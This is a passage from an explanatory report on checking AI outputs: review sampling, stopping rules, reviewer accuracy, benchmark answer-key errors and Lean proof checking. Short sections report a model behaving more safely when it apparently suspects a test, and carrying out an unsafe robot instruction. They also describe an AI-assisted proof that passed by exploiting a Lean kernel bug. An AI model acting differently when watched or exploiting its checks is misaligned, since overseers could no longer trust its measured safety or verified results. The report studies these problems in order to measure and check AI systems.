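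Kaur also argues against dismissing clean results, because they are good evidence about common failures. A run of 520 prompts without a failure shifts the odds towards a harm rate of 0.5% rather than 1% by a factor of about 14. For a rate of 0.05% rather than 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3.

For rare harms, a skilled attacker may be more useful than a longer list of prompts. Suppose an attack would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. By Kaur's calculation, one failed attack is then as reassuring as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. Those success rates are invented, and a laboratory could measure the 90% rate only by attacking a model it knows to be dangerous. It would also have to count 100 prompts as one attempt if an expert adapted each prompt to the previous answer.

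### Checking the riskiest answers more often

To catch more errors, the organisation could give the high-stakes answers 300 of its 500 checks.

| Group | Answers | Checks | Errors found | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 1,000 | 300 | 72 | 24% |
| Other | 9,000 | 200 | 22 | 11% |

This plan finds 94 errors, compared with about 62 in a simple random sample. But 94 out of 500 is 18.8%, which badly overstates the error rate because 60% of the checks went to 10% of the answers. The organisation has to weight each group by its share of all answers:

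0.1 × 24% + 0.9 × 11% = 12.3%

The price is a wider margin:

±1.96 × √(0.1² × 0.24 × 0.76/300 + 0.9² × 0.11 × 0.89/200) = ±3.9 points

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 ordinary checks, each of which stands for 45 answers.

About 1,136 errors still go out. Even if reviewers checked only high-stakes answers, they would find 120 errors and miss 1,110. Sampling can measure quality, but it can't ensure quality at this scale unless the organisation acts on the errors found. If half of the 72 high-stakes errors came from one outdated page in the benefits handbook, correcting that page would prevent about 120 errors every week, more than the reviewers catch.

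A team that cared only about the estimate would divide its checks very differently. Neyman allocation, the classical rule, makes the number of checks in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its results. The team would then check 66 high-stakes outputs and 434 others. Its margin of error would be ±2.8 points, hardly better than the ±2.9 it would get by ignoring the groups.

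Grouping helps more when the groups differ more. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on data that people had already labelled in full, so they could compare each sampling method's estimate with the true average. They sorted responses into ten bands by an AI judge's score and sampled each band in proportion to its size. This cut the average squared error by 7% to 38% on human preference data and by two-thirds for one question-answering system.

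Moving checks towards the bands where the judge's scores suggested uncertainty was riskier. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect ranged from a further cut of 49.5% to an increase of 71.7%. In the worst case, the judge rated its top-scoring answers as almost certain to have support in their sources, so that band's quota fell from 25 checks to five, but people found support for only 77% of those answers. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend starting with proportional sampling and a weighted average.

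Other methods that place checks where they most improve an estimate have also brought modest gains on real data. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reduced squared error by about 16% compared with random sampling, while proportional sampling alone reduced it by about 9%. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer human labels in simulations, but at most 4.5% fewer in a real survey. In the running case, 4.5% would be about 22 checks a week. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), the savings are largest when an AI judge predicts human ratings well for some kinds of output and badly for others.

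### Where to spend the next reviewer hour

For catching errors, the organisation also has to consider how much harm each one does. It can rank the available checks by the harm they are likely to prevent per minute:

value per minute = chance of error × harm × chance of detection / minutes

Harm here means the loss that a correction would avoid. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Answer about | Chance of error | Harm | Chance of detection | Minutes | Value per minute |
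|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal deadlines | 5% | $1,000 | 95% | 3 | $15.83 |
| Payment amounts | 24% | $200 | 90% | 12 | $3.60 |
| Complex eligibility | 30% | $500 | 50% | 40 | $1.88 |
| General information | 11% | $20 | 80% | 12 | $0.15 |

Deadlines come first even though they have the fewest errors, because a wrong one can make somebody lose their appeal and a reviewer can look up the right one in three minutes. Eligibility assessments have the most errors, but checking one takes 40 minutes and misses half the errors. A reviewer paid $50 an hour costs about $0.83 a minute, so on these figures it isn't worth checking general information to catch individual errors.

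Estimates of harm are often little better than guesses, but the ranking can stay the same even when they are badly wrong. Deadlines would stay at the top unless the organisation had overstated the harm from deadline errors more than fourfold relative to the harm from payment errors.

A bigger problem is that the rule depends on error rates, which the organisation can learn only by checking. If nobody checks general information, the organisation will keep assuming an 11% error rate after a new model has raised it to 30%. It could avoid this by reserving 100 checks a week for a random sample of all answers. One week's sample would have a margin of error of ±6.4 percentage points, and four weeks' samples combined would have ±3.2, if the system had not changed in that time.

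### Screening many answers to inspect a few

An AI system could also screen all 10,000 answers and pick the 500 that look most suspicious. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives a limit on how much this can help. If a share p of all items is of the kind reviewers are looking for, the share among the items they inspect can be at most

p + √(0.35 × J × K/B)

where K is the number of items screened and B the number inspected. J is the information that the screen gives about each item, in bits. (One bit would settle a yes-or-no question with even odds.)

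Labelling answers as high-stakes or not is a weak screen. With the error rates above, the label provides about 0.0085 bits of information per answer. The formula then limits the share of checks that find an error to 37%, or about 183 in 500. The organisation can do no better with this label than to check only high-stakes answers, which finds 120 errors, so the formula gives an upper limit rather than a forecast.

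Because of the square root, a screen must provide four times as much information to double the boost. The ceiling on the boost also grows with the square root of the number of items screened per inspection, so screening ten times as many items for the same number of inspections raises it about 3.2 times. If the screening scores follow a bell curve, the actual boost rises only about 1.4 times, because extreme scores are rare. A screen that occasionally finds something decisive, such as a deadline that has already passed, therefore benefits more from a large pool than one that slightly improves the ranking of every answer.

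You's model assumes that items are independent, that every inspection costs the same, and that nobody tailors items to pass the screen. The last assumption may be reasonable for an organisation's own drafts, but it is much less reasonable for a conference or journal, where authors can learn what passes the screen.

Screening is even harder when correct items are rare, as in a search for new proofs. Suppose a screen accepts 90% of correct candidates and 2% of wrong ones. If 1,000 of 10,000 candidates are correct, it accepts 900 correct and 180 wrong, so one in six accepted candidates is wrong. If only 100 are correct, it accepts 90 correct and 198 wrong, so more than two-thirds are wrong. *NOVA* calls this the "contamination trap": as a system uses up the easy discoveries, a previously tolerable false-accept rate lets wrong results outnumber right ones.

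An AI screen can still save experts time if they review everything it passes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested a screen that proposes specific errors in a mathematical solution and then checks several times whether each is real. With the loss of valid solutions held to 5%, it sent experts 46% fewer invalid ones on average than a screen based on votes. The reduction was 52% on competition problems but only 34% on research problems, where experts' time is probably scarcer.

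### When to stop checking

A team can decide in advance what result would be enough to stop, instead of fixing the number of checks, but it should not keep checking until the result looks good. Suppose the organisation wants an error rate below 10% and the true rate is 12.3%. If reviewers calculate the rate once, after checking 500 answers, they have about a 5% chance of a falsely reassuring result. If they calculate it after every 50 answers and stop as soon as it is below 10%, the chance is about 25% at the first look, and every later look adds to it.

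*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) measured the same effect in simulated studies of two groups of pupils with no real difference between them. A standard test should show a difference in 5% of such studies. When the simulated researchers tested 100 times as the data came in, at least one test showed a difference in 37.6% of the studies.

Medical trials deal with this by planning in advance when to look at the results and requiring stronger evidence at each look. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to AI models. In its version, a team planning five looks would require a p-value below about 0.016 at each one, instead of 0.05. The team can then stop early without raising the overall risk of a false alarm, although it may need a somewhat larger sample if the difference is small. Several of the paper's stopping rules would suit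 the running case.

| Reason to stop | Example |
|---|---|
| The estimate is precise enough | The margin has reached ±3 points |
| The result is clearly on one side of a limit | The whole interval is above 10% |
| Two versions are close enough | Any difference is very likely under 1 point |
| A useful improvement has become unlikely | A more expensive model shows no sign of being better |
| More checks add little | Another 100 would narrow the margin by less than 0.3 points |

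Stopping once the estimate reaches a chosen precision is fairly safe because the decision doesn't depend on whether the results look good. The number of checks also adjusts to the system's error rate. A margin of ±3 points takes about 460 checks if 12.3% of answers are wrong, but only about 200 if 5% are.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tool for this. In nine trials, the tool saved between 57% and 97% of the planned model runs, and the scores differed from the full results by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human reviewers will probably save less, because many of the runs in the trials repeated a question. Each trial put about 200 questions to a model ten times, whereas the organisation's reviewers check 500 different answers once each.

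Early stopping is most dangerous for rare events, because the first few hundred results may contain none. When the measured rate is below 1%, Pilditch's tool widens its uncertainty estimate fivefold before checking whether to stop. The method also requires reviewers to check outputs in random order. If they take the short, easy answers first, they may stop before reaching the difficult ones. Changing the model halfway through has a similar effect, so the team should then start counting again.

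### How many judgements a model comparison needs

Many evaluations ask people which of two models' answers they prefer, instead of whether each answer is correct. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates how many such judgements it takes to tell two models apart. If δ is the distance between the better model's win rate and 50%, then

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

Detecting a real difference between two models takes about 66 judgements if one wins 70% of the time, about 731 if it wins 56%, and about 26,300 if it wins 51%. These figures allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and give a 90% chance of detecting a real difference.

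Lee looked at 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on answers. Each pair had at least 200 judgements that were not ties. In half of the pairs, the winner was so clear that about 26 judgements would have been enough to identify it. But in six pairs (17.6%), the win rate was within ten percentage points of 50%, and the typical pair in this group needed about 506 judgements. Lee warns that when a comparison finds no difference, it often has too few judgements to detect one.

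Choosing the questions carefully may not help. Lee proves that if every type of question is roughly as useful for telling which model is better, no way of distributing the judgements does much better than following the natural mix. Concentrating on certain questions helps only if most of the difference between the models shows up there.

Lee also argues that curated questions make differences between models easier to detect, but the evidence is mixed. Results varied less from question to question on MT-Bench, a curated test, than on Chatbot Arena. But win rates were also typically closer to even on MT-Bench, with a median distance of 28.5 points compared with 32.1, which makes differences harder to detect.

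The formula gives a best case because it leaves out ties and treats every judgement as independent. If 30% of comparisons end in a tie, getting 731 usable judgements takes about 1,044 comparisons. GDPval's professionals took over an hour per comparison, so at their pace this would take more than 1,000 hours.

Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to estimate how many the full comparison needs, but a pilot that small can easily mislead. If a model wins 56% of 50 judgements, the margin of error is about ±14 points. Its true win rate could be 70%, which would take 66 judgements to confirm, or 42%, which would make it the worse model. It would be safer for a team to decide what win rate would justify switching models and plan enough judgements to detect it.

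### When errors cluster

The margin formulas assume that each check provides separate evidence. That may be false if reviewers pull ten answers at a time from the same folder, since one outdated handbook page can make all ten wrong. The usual correction divides the number of checks by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of checks in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 500 checks are then worth about 263, and the margin grows from ±2.9 to ±4.0 points.

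Picking individual answers at random from the whole week avoids this problem when estimating that week's error rate, even if the errors are clustered. That rate isn't a safe guide to the next week's, because by then the organisation may have corrected the page or another page may have gone out of date.

Tests with many questions generated from a few templates can have much larger design effects. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each rule, and models tended to get all the questions on a rule right or all of them wrong. The test therefore gave only about as much information as 130 independent questions, which widened its margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points.

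Clustering can also increase the number of questions needed to compare two models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined nine pairs of closely ranked models on a general knowledge test with 12,032 questions. For one pair, accounting for clustering by subject raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains. That pair was an extreme case, since the typical design effect (the factor by which clustering multiplies the number needed) was only 1.88, but a team can't tell how much clustering affects its own comparison without measuring it.

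### When the requests change

The overall error rate can rise even if the model stays the same. If high-stakes questions grow from 10% to 30% of the total, the rate goes from 12.3% to 14.9%. The organisation can calculate this without new checks, because it already has an error rate for each group. It has no error rate for questions about a new benefit, so it should check some of those answers as soon as they appear.

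A test that doesn't resemble real use has the same weakness from the start. Kaur compared two common safety tests with 9,089 real questions from users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real questions. This is partly deliberate, since the tests imitate attackers and most users aren't attackers. But a clean result on these tests gives little evidence about ordinary use, and there is no large public collection of real attacks to check how well the tests imitate them.

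### When a model detects the test

The model may also behave differently during a test. *SayDo* (2026) examined whether AI models that control robots avoid hazardous actions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning suggested it might be in a test, and in 39% of the others. If recognising the test caused the difference, the results would make the model look safer than it is. But the episodes may have differed in other ways, such as how obvious the hazard was. In one episode, the model's written reasoning described the situation as a simulated test in which refusing might be correct, but the model still carried out the unsafe instruction.

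The bias can also go the other way. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave worse in a simulation because its actions have no real consequences. Kaplan cites research in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as usual, but also a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. So a team can't correct for this by adding a few points to its error rate.

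Auditing a sample of real answers largely avoids the problem. If the organisation picks the 500 answers after the model has written all 10,000, nothing in a request can reveal that a reviewer will read the reply. This works only for answers that the organisation can hold back or correct in time. If an action is dangerous as soon as the model takes it, the organisation has to test the model beforehand.

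## Measuring how accurate the human checkers are

The sampling formulas treat every reviewer's verdict as correct, but reviewers miss errors. If 12.3% of the answers are wrong and reviewers notice four errors in five, 500 checks will show an error rate of about 9.8%. An organisation that wants to stay below 10% would wrongly conclude that it had met its target. Checking more answers would not help, because a larger sample would only estimate the same wrong figure more precisely. If the reviewers later noticed only three errors in five, the measured rate would drop to 7.4% and the AI would appear to have improved.

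A human label, meaning one person's recorded verdict on one output, is a measurement and has its own error. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) lists inattention, fatigue, lack of expertise, poor task design and ambiguous instructions among the causes. Knowing the cause helps in choosing a remedy. If one reviewer fails an answer for leaving out the appeal deadline and another passes it because nobody asked about appeals, the instructions need rewriting. A reviewer who doesn't know that a rule has changed will miss errors about that rule even when well rested.

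Reviewers can also become less accurate because the AI has improved. People who rarely see an error may stop expecting one, as Lijo's AI reviewer did when its instructions gave a low error rate. Resnick and colleagues add that a change in the mix of items can change how people judge borderline cases. A team that measured its reviewers' accuracy on last year's model may need to measure it again.

### Facts and taste

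If two reviewers disagree about whether an appeal deadline is 30 or 60 days away, at least one is wrong, but if they disagree about whether a letter sounds cold, they may just have different tastes, as may the letter's recipients.

A majority vote hides differences in taste. Suppose 60% of people would find a letter cold. A program that calls such letters cold agrees with 60% of people, but it matches the majority of a three-person panel 65% of the time and the majority of a very large panel almost always. Resnick and colleagues therefore recommend scoring a program against one person at a time and averaging the scores.

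For facts, the best standard is the truth, even if the team can look it up for only some of the answers. A majority vote of reviewers is a risky substitute. If only 40% of reviewers know that a rule has changed, one reviewer picked at random will be right 40% of the time, and the majority of three only 35% of the time. Resnick and colleagues prove that no panel size guarantees that a program's score against the panel's vote will match its score against the truth. Scoring against a larger panel can also rank two programs in the wrong order when scoring against a single reviewer would have ranked them correctly.

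The teachers in *VeriMath* judged both facts and suitability, without seeing which model had written an item or how the system had checked it. Most items were correct and matched the curriculum, and the pass rate was low (56%) mainly because of problems with level and clarity. A more lenient group of teachers might have passed many more items without disagreeing about the mathematics. The pass rate is based on only 83 completed reviews, so its margin of error is about ±11 points. It also doesn't measure how many faults the teachers missed.

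### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose reviewers A and B independently check the same 100 answers. A finds 12 errors and B finds 10, including 8 that A also found.

| | B finds an error | B passes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A finds an error | 8 | 4 |
| A passes the answer | 2 | 86 |

They agree on 94 answers, which sounds impressive, but they would agree on most answers even if they marked errors at random, because both pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two people, corrects for this:

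κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, both checkers would find an error in 0.12 × 0.10 = 1.2% of answers and pass 0.88 × 0.90 = 79.2%, so they would agree on 80.4%. Kappa (κ) is therefore (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

If A and B had each found just two errors, with none in common, they would have agreed on 96 answers, more than before. Kappa would have been about −0.02, which correctly shows that neither reviewer's findings support the other's.

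Reviewers can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Two people who rely on the same outdated handbook may agree on the same wrong deadline. To learn how many errors reviewers miss, a team needs to either test them on errors it already knows about or estimate how many errors nobody found.

### Planting known errors

The team takes answers it has confirmed are correct and puts one error in each, such as a wrong date or payment amount. It mixes these into the normal queue without telling reviewers which they are. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is an estimate of their catch rate, the share of real errors they notice. Including some confirmed answers unchanged shows how often reviewers reject correct work. The team also has to keep a list of the altered answers so it can remove any that reviewers approve before the public sees them.

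If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 80%, with a margin of about ±11 points. Planting ten errors a week would take five weeks and use two of the 100 reviewer hours each week. Planting all 50 in one week would raise the share of wrong answers in the queue from 10% to 19%, and reviewers who kept finding errors might start looking harder than usual. If reviewers normally see an AI's suggestions while they work, they should see them during the test too, because suggestions can change what people miss.

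The result also depends on which errors the team plants. Altered dates are easy to create and probably easier to spot than a missing condition, so a test made up only of altered dates will overstate the reviewers' accuracy. Real mistakes that earlier checks missed are better to plant. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) classifies errors in policy research, then measures how many of them AI checkers detect. In July 2026 one model reached 99%, but only on the part of the test with single errors. A team testing people could use a similar list to plant every important kind of error and report a separate catch rate for each.

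### Estimating the errors that both reviewers missed

Capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, works with real errors instead of planted ones. In the example above, B found 8 of A's 12 errors, or two-thirds. If B also found two-thirds of all the errors, then B's 10 imply a total of 15:

total errors ≈ A's errors × B's errors / errors in common = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together they found 14 different errors, so they probably both missed one. The same reasoning gives A a catch rate of 8 out of 10.

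Before the formula is used, somebody has to confirm that the 14 are real errors, and A and B must not have seen each other's verdicts. The estimate is also unreliable when the numbers are small. If A and B had shared seven errors instead of eight, the estimate would have been 17 errors, including two that both missed.

A more serious problem is that some errors are hard for every reviewer to spot. Suppose another ten of the 100 answers are wrong because of a rule change that neither reviewer has heard about. A still finds 12 errors and B finds 10, with 8 found by both. The estimate stays at 15, although there are now 25 errors.

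The estimate is too low even if the hard errors aren't completely invisible. Suppose there are 20 errors, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each of ten easy ones and a 20% chance of catching each of ten hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 11, and they share 8.5. The formula gives 11 × 11 / 8.5, or about 14. In general, if both reviewers have the same chance p of catching a particular error, and p varies from error to error,

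estimate ≈ true number × (average of p)² / average of p²

The average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the estimate is too low unless all the errors are equally hard to find.

Reviewers with different strengths can make the estimate too high. Suppose A has a 90% chance of catching each of ten errors in the figures and a 20% chance of catching each of ten errors in the law, and B has the reverse. On average, each finds 11 errors, but only 3.6 are found by both. The formula then gives 34 errors instead of 20. It works best with two reviewers of similar background, as long as the team also plants some errors it suspects both would miss.

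### Wrong answers in expert-written tests

Shared blind spots are a particular concern for the tests that AI developers use to compare models, because a wrong answer in the key affects every model's score. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very difficult academic questions that experts wrote and other experts reviewed. However, the instructions did not require reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*).

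In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. An AI agent searched the scientific literature, and independent experts also assessed the answers (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research supported about half of the official answers and conflicted with about 29% (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). About a fifth depended on interpretation.

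The way the organisers chose questions probably made this worse. They accepted only questions that leading models got wrong, and a correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong key, and the models answer 85% of the other 950 correctly. The models will be marked wrong on all 50 and on about 143 of the others, so roughly a quarter of the accepted questions will have a wrong key, compared with 5% of the candidates.

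When the organisers later reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to count an answer as faulty. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of something that settled the question, such as a decades-old paper, so a vote among the reviewers could have given the wrong result.

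*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the whole exam, keeping 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Not all of the revised questions had wrong answers, because some revisions corrected only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. Where the question or answer changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Two teams of experts independently proposed each repair and other experts made the final decision, but AI models also helped to check the questions, which may have favoured corrections that models tend to agree with.

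*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined why 98 AI answers to the exam's physics questions were rejected. The test was at fault in 86 cases, the grader in four and the model in eight. Experts also found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in another physics test, on condensed matter theory.

Benchmarks can contain many errors even after careful expert vetting. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes FrontierMath as a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and that typically take a researcher hours to solve. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the 350 problems. Epoch then corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*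 (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

We can't infer much from these figures about how often a reviewer would get a benefits deadline wrong, because the tests are unusually hard to check. Researchers ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older and easier test, and found that the answer key was wrong on 63 of 69 disputed questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). That is only about 1.2% of all the questions they ran. The true figure may be higher, because looking for disputes misses any error that the models and the key share.

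Even a modest number of wrong labels can make a program's score hard to interpret. In an example from Resnick and colleagues, 90% of the labels are right and a program agrees with 90% of all the labels. The program could be perfect and disagree only with the wrong labels, or it could be right just 80% of the time, repeating every mistake in the labels and making as many of its own.

### How many people a classifier is worth

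Some programs sort outputs into categories, such as friendly and unfriendly letters, and people often disagree about the right category. If a program agrees with a typical reviewer 80% of the time, and two reviewers agree with each other only 75% of the time, the program predicts a reviewer's verdict better than another reviewer would. Resnick and colleagues measure this with rater equivalence, the smallest number of people whose combined verdicts predict another person's verdict at least as well as the program does.

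To calculate it, a team collects several people's verdicts on the same items and sets one person's aside. It combines the verdicts of one, two, three or more of the others, then scores how well each of these panels, and the program, predicts the missing verdict. A result of 1.96 means that the program predicts as well as a panel with two people for 96% of items and one person for the rest. Resnick and colleagues calculated it for three cases from earlier research.

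| What predicted people's verdicts | What people judged | Rater equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier from Jigsaw, a Google unit | Whether a Wikipedia comment was a personal attack | 7.63 |
| A classifier based on the language of tweets | Whether a news event was certainly accurate | 0.48 |
| Vote totals on the website Reddit | Which of two images a person preferred | 2.39 |

The news classifier was about as useful as asking one person about 48% of the events and assuming the usual rate for the rest. Reddit's totals, which often included hundreds or thousands of votes, predicted a person's choice less well than a poll of three people.

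The figure of 7.63 is imprecise because an eighth person adds very little to a panel of seven. It also depends on how the team combines people's verdicts. When Resnick and colleagues used the raw share of votes as a probability, Reddit's equivalence rose to 11.41. The human panels had become worse, because this method treats a single person's vote as near certainty, while the vote totals were no more informative than before.

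Rater equivalence suits matters of taste better than matters of fact. A program that judges tone as well as eight people combined could still give the same wrong deadline as all eight.

### One checker, two or three

For the same number of hours, checking more answers once usually catches more errors than checking fewer answers twice. In the running case, checking 500 answers once catches 40 of the 50 errors. If two reviewers check the same 250 answers and their mistakes are independent, they catch 24 of the 25 errors in those answers. A second check makes most sense where a missed error would do a lot of harm, as with appeal deadlines.

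Double-checking a small random share of ordinary answers also makes sense, as a way to measure the reviewers. If 50 answers a week get two checks and 400 get one, the team catches about 37 errors instead of 40. After ten weeks it has 500 double-checked answers with about 50 errors, enough for a useful capture–recapture estimate. Without any double checks, it would have to rely on planted errors. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) had one former science teacher with ten years' experience check 240 AI-written questions and answers that the teacher had not seen before. One person's verdicts on new material can't show how many errors that person missed.

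If each reviewer passes 96% of correct answers and catches 80% of wrong ones, A, B and their colleagues will disagree on about five of the 50 double-checked answers each week. Most of these disputes will be about correct answers that one reviewer rejected. Settling them takes a third person about an hour. For a factual dispute, that person should look up the source or know the subject better than the other two, since a third guess adds little. For a dispute about taste, the team can record the split, or clarify its standard if the same disagreement keeps recurring. The third person should be able to leave a case undecided, as Zhai and colleagues did with 689 questions. They should also recheck a few answers that both reviewers passed, because reviewers who make the same mistake won't disagree.

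Once the team knows its catch rate, it can correct the measured error rate for the errors that reviewers missed:

corrected error rate = confirmed errors / (answers checked × catch rate)

If reviewers find 40 confirmed errors in 500 single checks and their catch rate is 80%, the estimated error rate is 40 / (500 × 0.8), or 10%, instead of the 8% they found. The formula counts only confirmed errors because reviewers also reject 18 correct answers. A team that doesn't confirm rejections also has to correct for wrongly rejected answers, as it would with an AI judge.

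The corrected error rate is only as accurate as the estimated catch rate. A catch rate estimated from 50 planted errors could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%, which puts the corrected error rate between 8.8% and 11.6%, even before allowing for the sampling margin. A single average catch rate can also mislead when some subjects are harder to check. If reviewers catch 95% of deadline errors but only half of the errors in complex eligibility answers, the team should correct the error rate for each group separately, then weight the results by the number of answers in each group.

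## Using tests and formal proofs in place of a reader

A program doesn't get tired or start skimming when errors become rare, so it avoids many of the mistakes that human reviewers make. It can also check all 10,000 answers every week and repeat the check whenever the model changes. But it checks only what someone has specified, and people still have to decide whether the specification covers what they need.

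For computer code, the usual specification is a test suite, a list of inputs with the correct result for each. A program runs the code on every input and accepts the code if all the results match. The organisation could test its letters similarly by having a program find the appeal deadline in each draft and compare it with the handbook.

A test suite can miss an error because nobody tried the input that reveals it. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so it would pass a test for primes on all 40 of those inputs, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A test suite can also fail to check a requirement. A letter might give the right deadline for an appeal but the wrong office to send it to, and more tests of the deadline would not reveal that.

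### How Lean checks a proof

A proof can cover every possible input. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checking takes so many steps that a computer normally does it.

In Lean, an author writes a theorem's statement as code and then writes the proof. A small program called the kernel checks the proof and rejects it if any step breaks Lean's rules. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that once the kernel accepts a proof, nobody needs to read it to know that it establishes the formal statement.

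Users have to rule out some shortcuts. Lean lets authors leave a step unfinished by writing "sorry", and it lets them add axioms, which are assumptions that need no proof. Lean's reference manual therefore recommends a command that lists every axiom behind a theorem. Only three standard axioms should appear, and an unfinished step shows up as an extra one. Lean's Comparator tool takes the theorem's statement from a separate file, so whoever submits the proof can't quietly change what it proves.

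The kernel can have bugs of its own. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a kernel bug, which Lean's developers fixed an hour after someone reported it. The proof also passed an old version of nanoda, a separately written kernel, which had a different bug. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its author had copied that part of the design. An additional kernel, like an additional human reviewer, adds more assurance when it doesn't miss the same errors as the others.

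*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, including one with a mathematical proof of its own consistency. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) records that six kernels accepted an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November, and that the proof used only the three standard axioms. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being asked.

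A proof that a program is correct also doesn't cover whatever the program runs on. De Moura (2026) describes in *Lean* how an AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean in early 2026. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved that it was correct for every possible input. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that testing the program with many unusual inputs exposed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that runs the verified code. A second bug, which could make the program stop working, involved a property that nobody had specified.

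### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a formal version that looks right but allows a, b and c to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Lean would therefore accept a disproof that sets a, b and c to 0 and n to 3, because 0 + 0 = 0. This would correctly disprove the formal version but not Fermat's theorem, which covers only positive numbers.

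A theorem statement that is too weak is harder to notice. For example, its author might accidentally require a number *a* to be both zero and positive. No number meets that condition, so the theorem has no counterexamples and Lean will accept a trivial proof. The author gets no error message, and the theorem's name may still suggest an impressive result.

A Lean expert can spot the mistake about Fermat in two lines of code, but other statements are much longer. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Lean's main library doesn't yet contain. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most complicated of them. According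 to the post, the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable evidence against a definition that is too narrow, since the theorem would then probably be false. It is weaker evidence against one that is too broad, which could make the theorem easier to prove.

People can check a statement without reading its proof. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), AI agents formalised a theorem behind a result in quantum computing. The team and one of the original theorem's authors checked the main statement and every definition it relied on, looking for weakened conclusions and unintended conditions.

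Even when every proof is valid, the text describing the proofs can often claim more than they establish. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* examined the 26 Lean files behind its own website. Six kernels accepted all of them, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, so a team should record the version of the checker as well as the version of the model.

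In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues support a large, coordinated formalization effort but warn that a poor one would probably do lasting damage. For example, a wrong definition in a shared library could do such damage because later theorems would build on it.

### What Lean checked in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an internal model presented progress on 372 mathematics problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code examined in the Xena post, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

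| Part of the release | What Lean could check | What it left to people |
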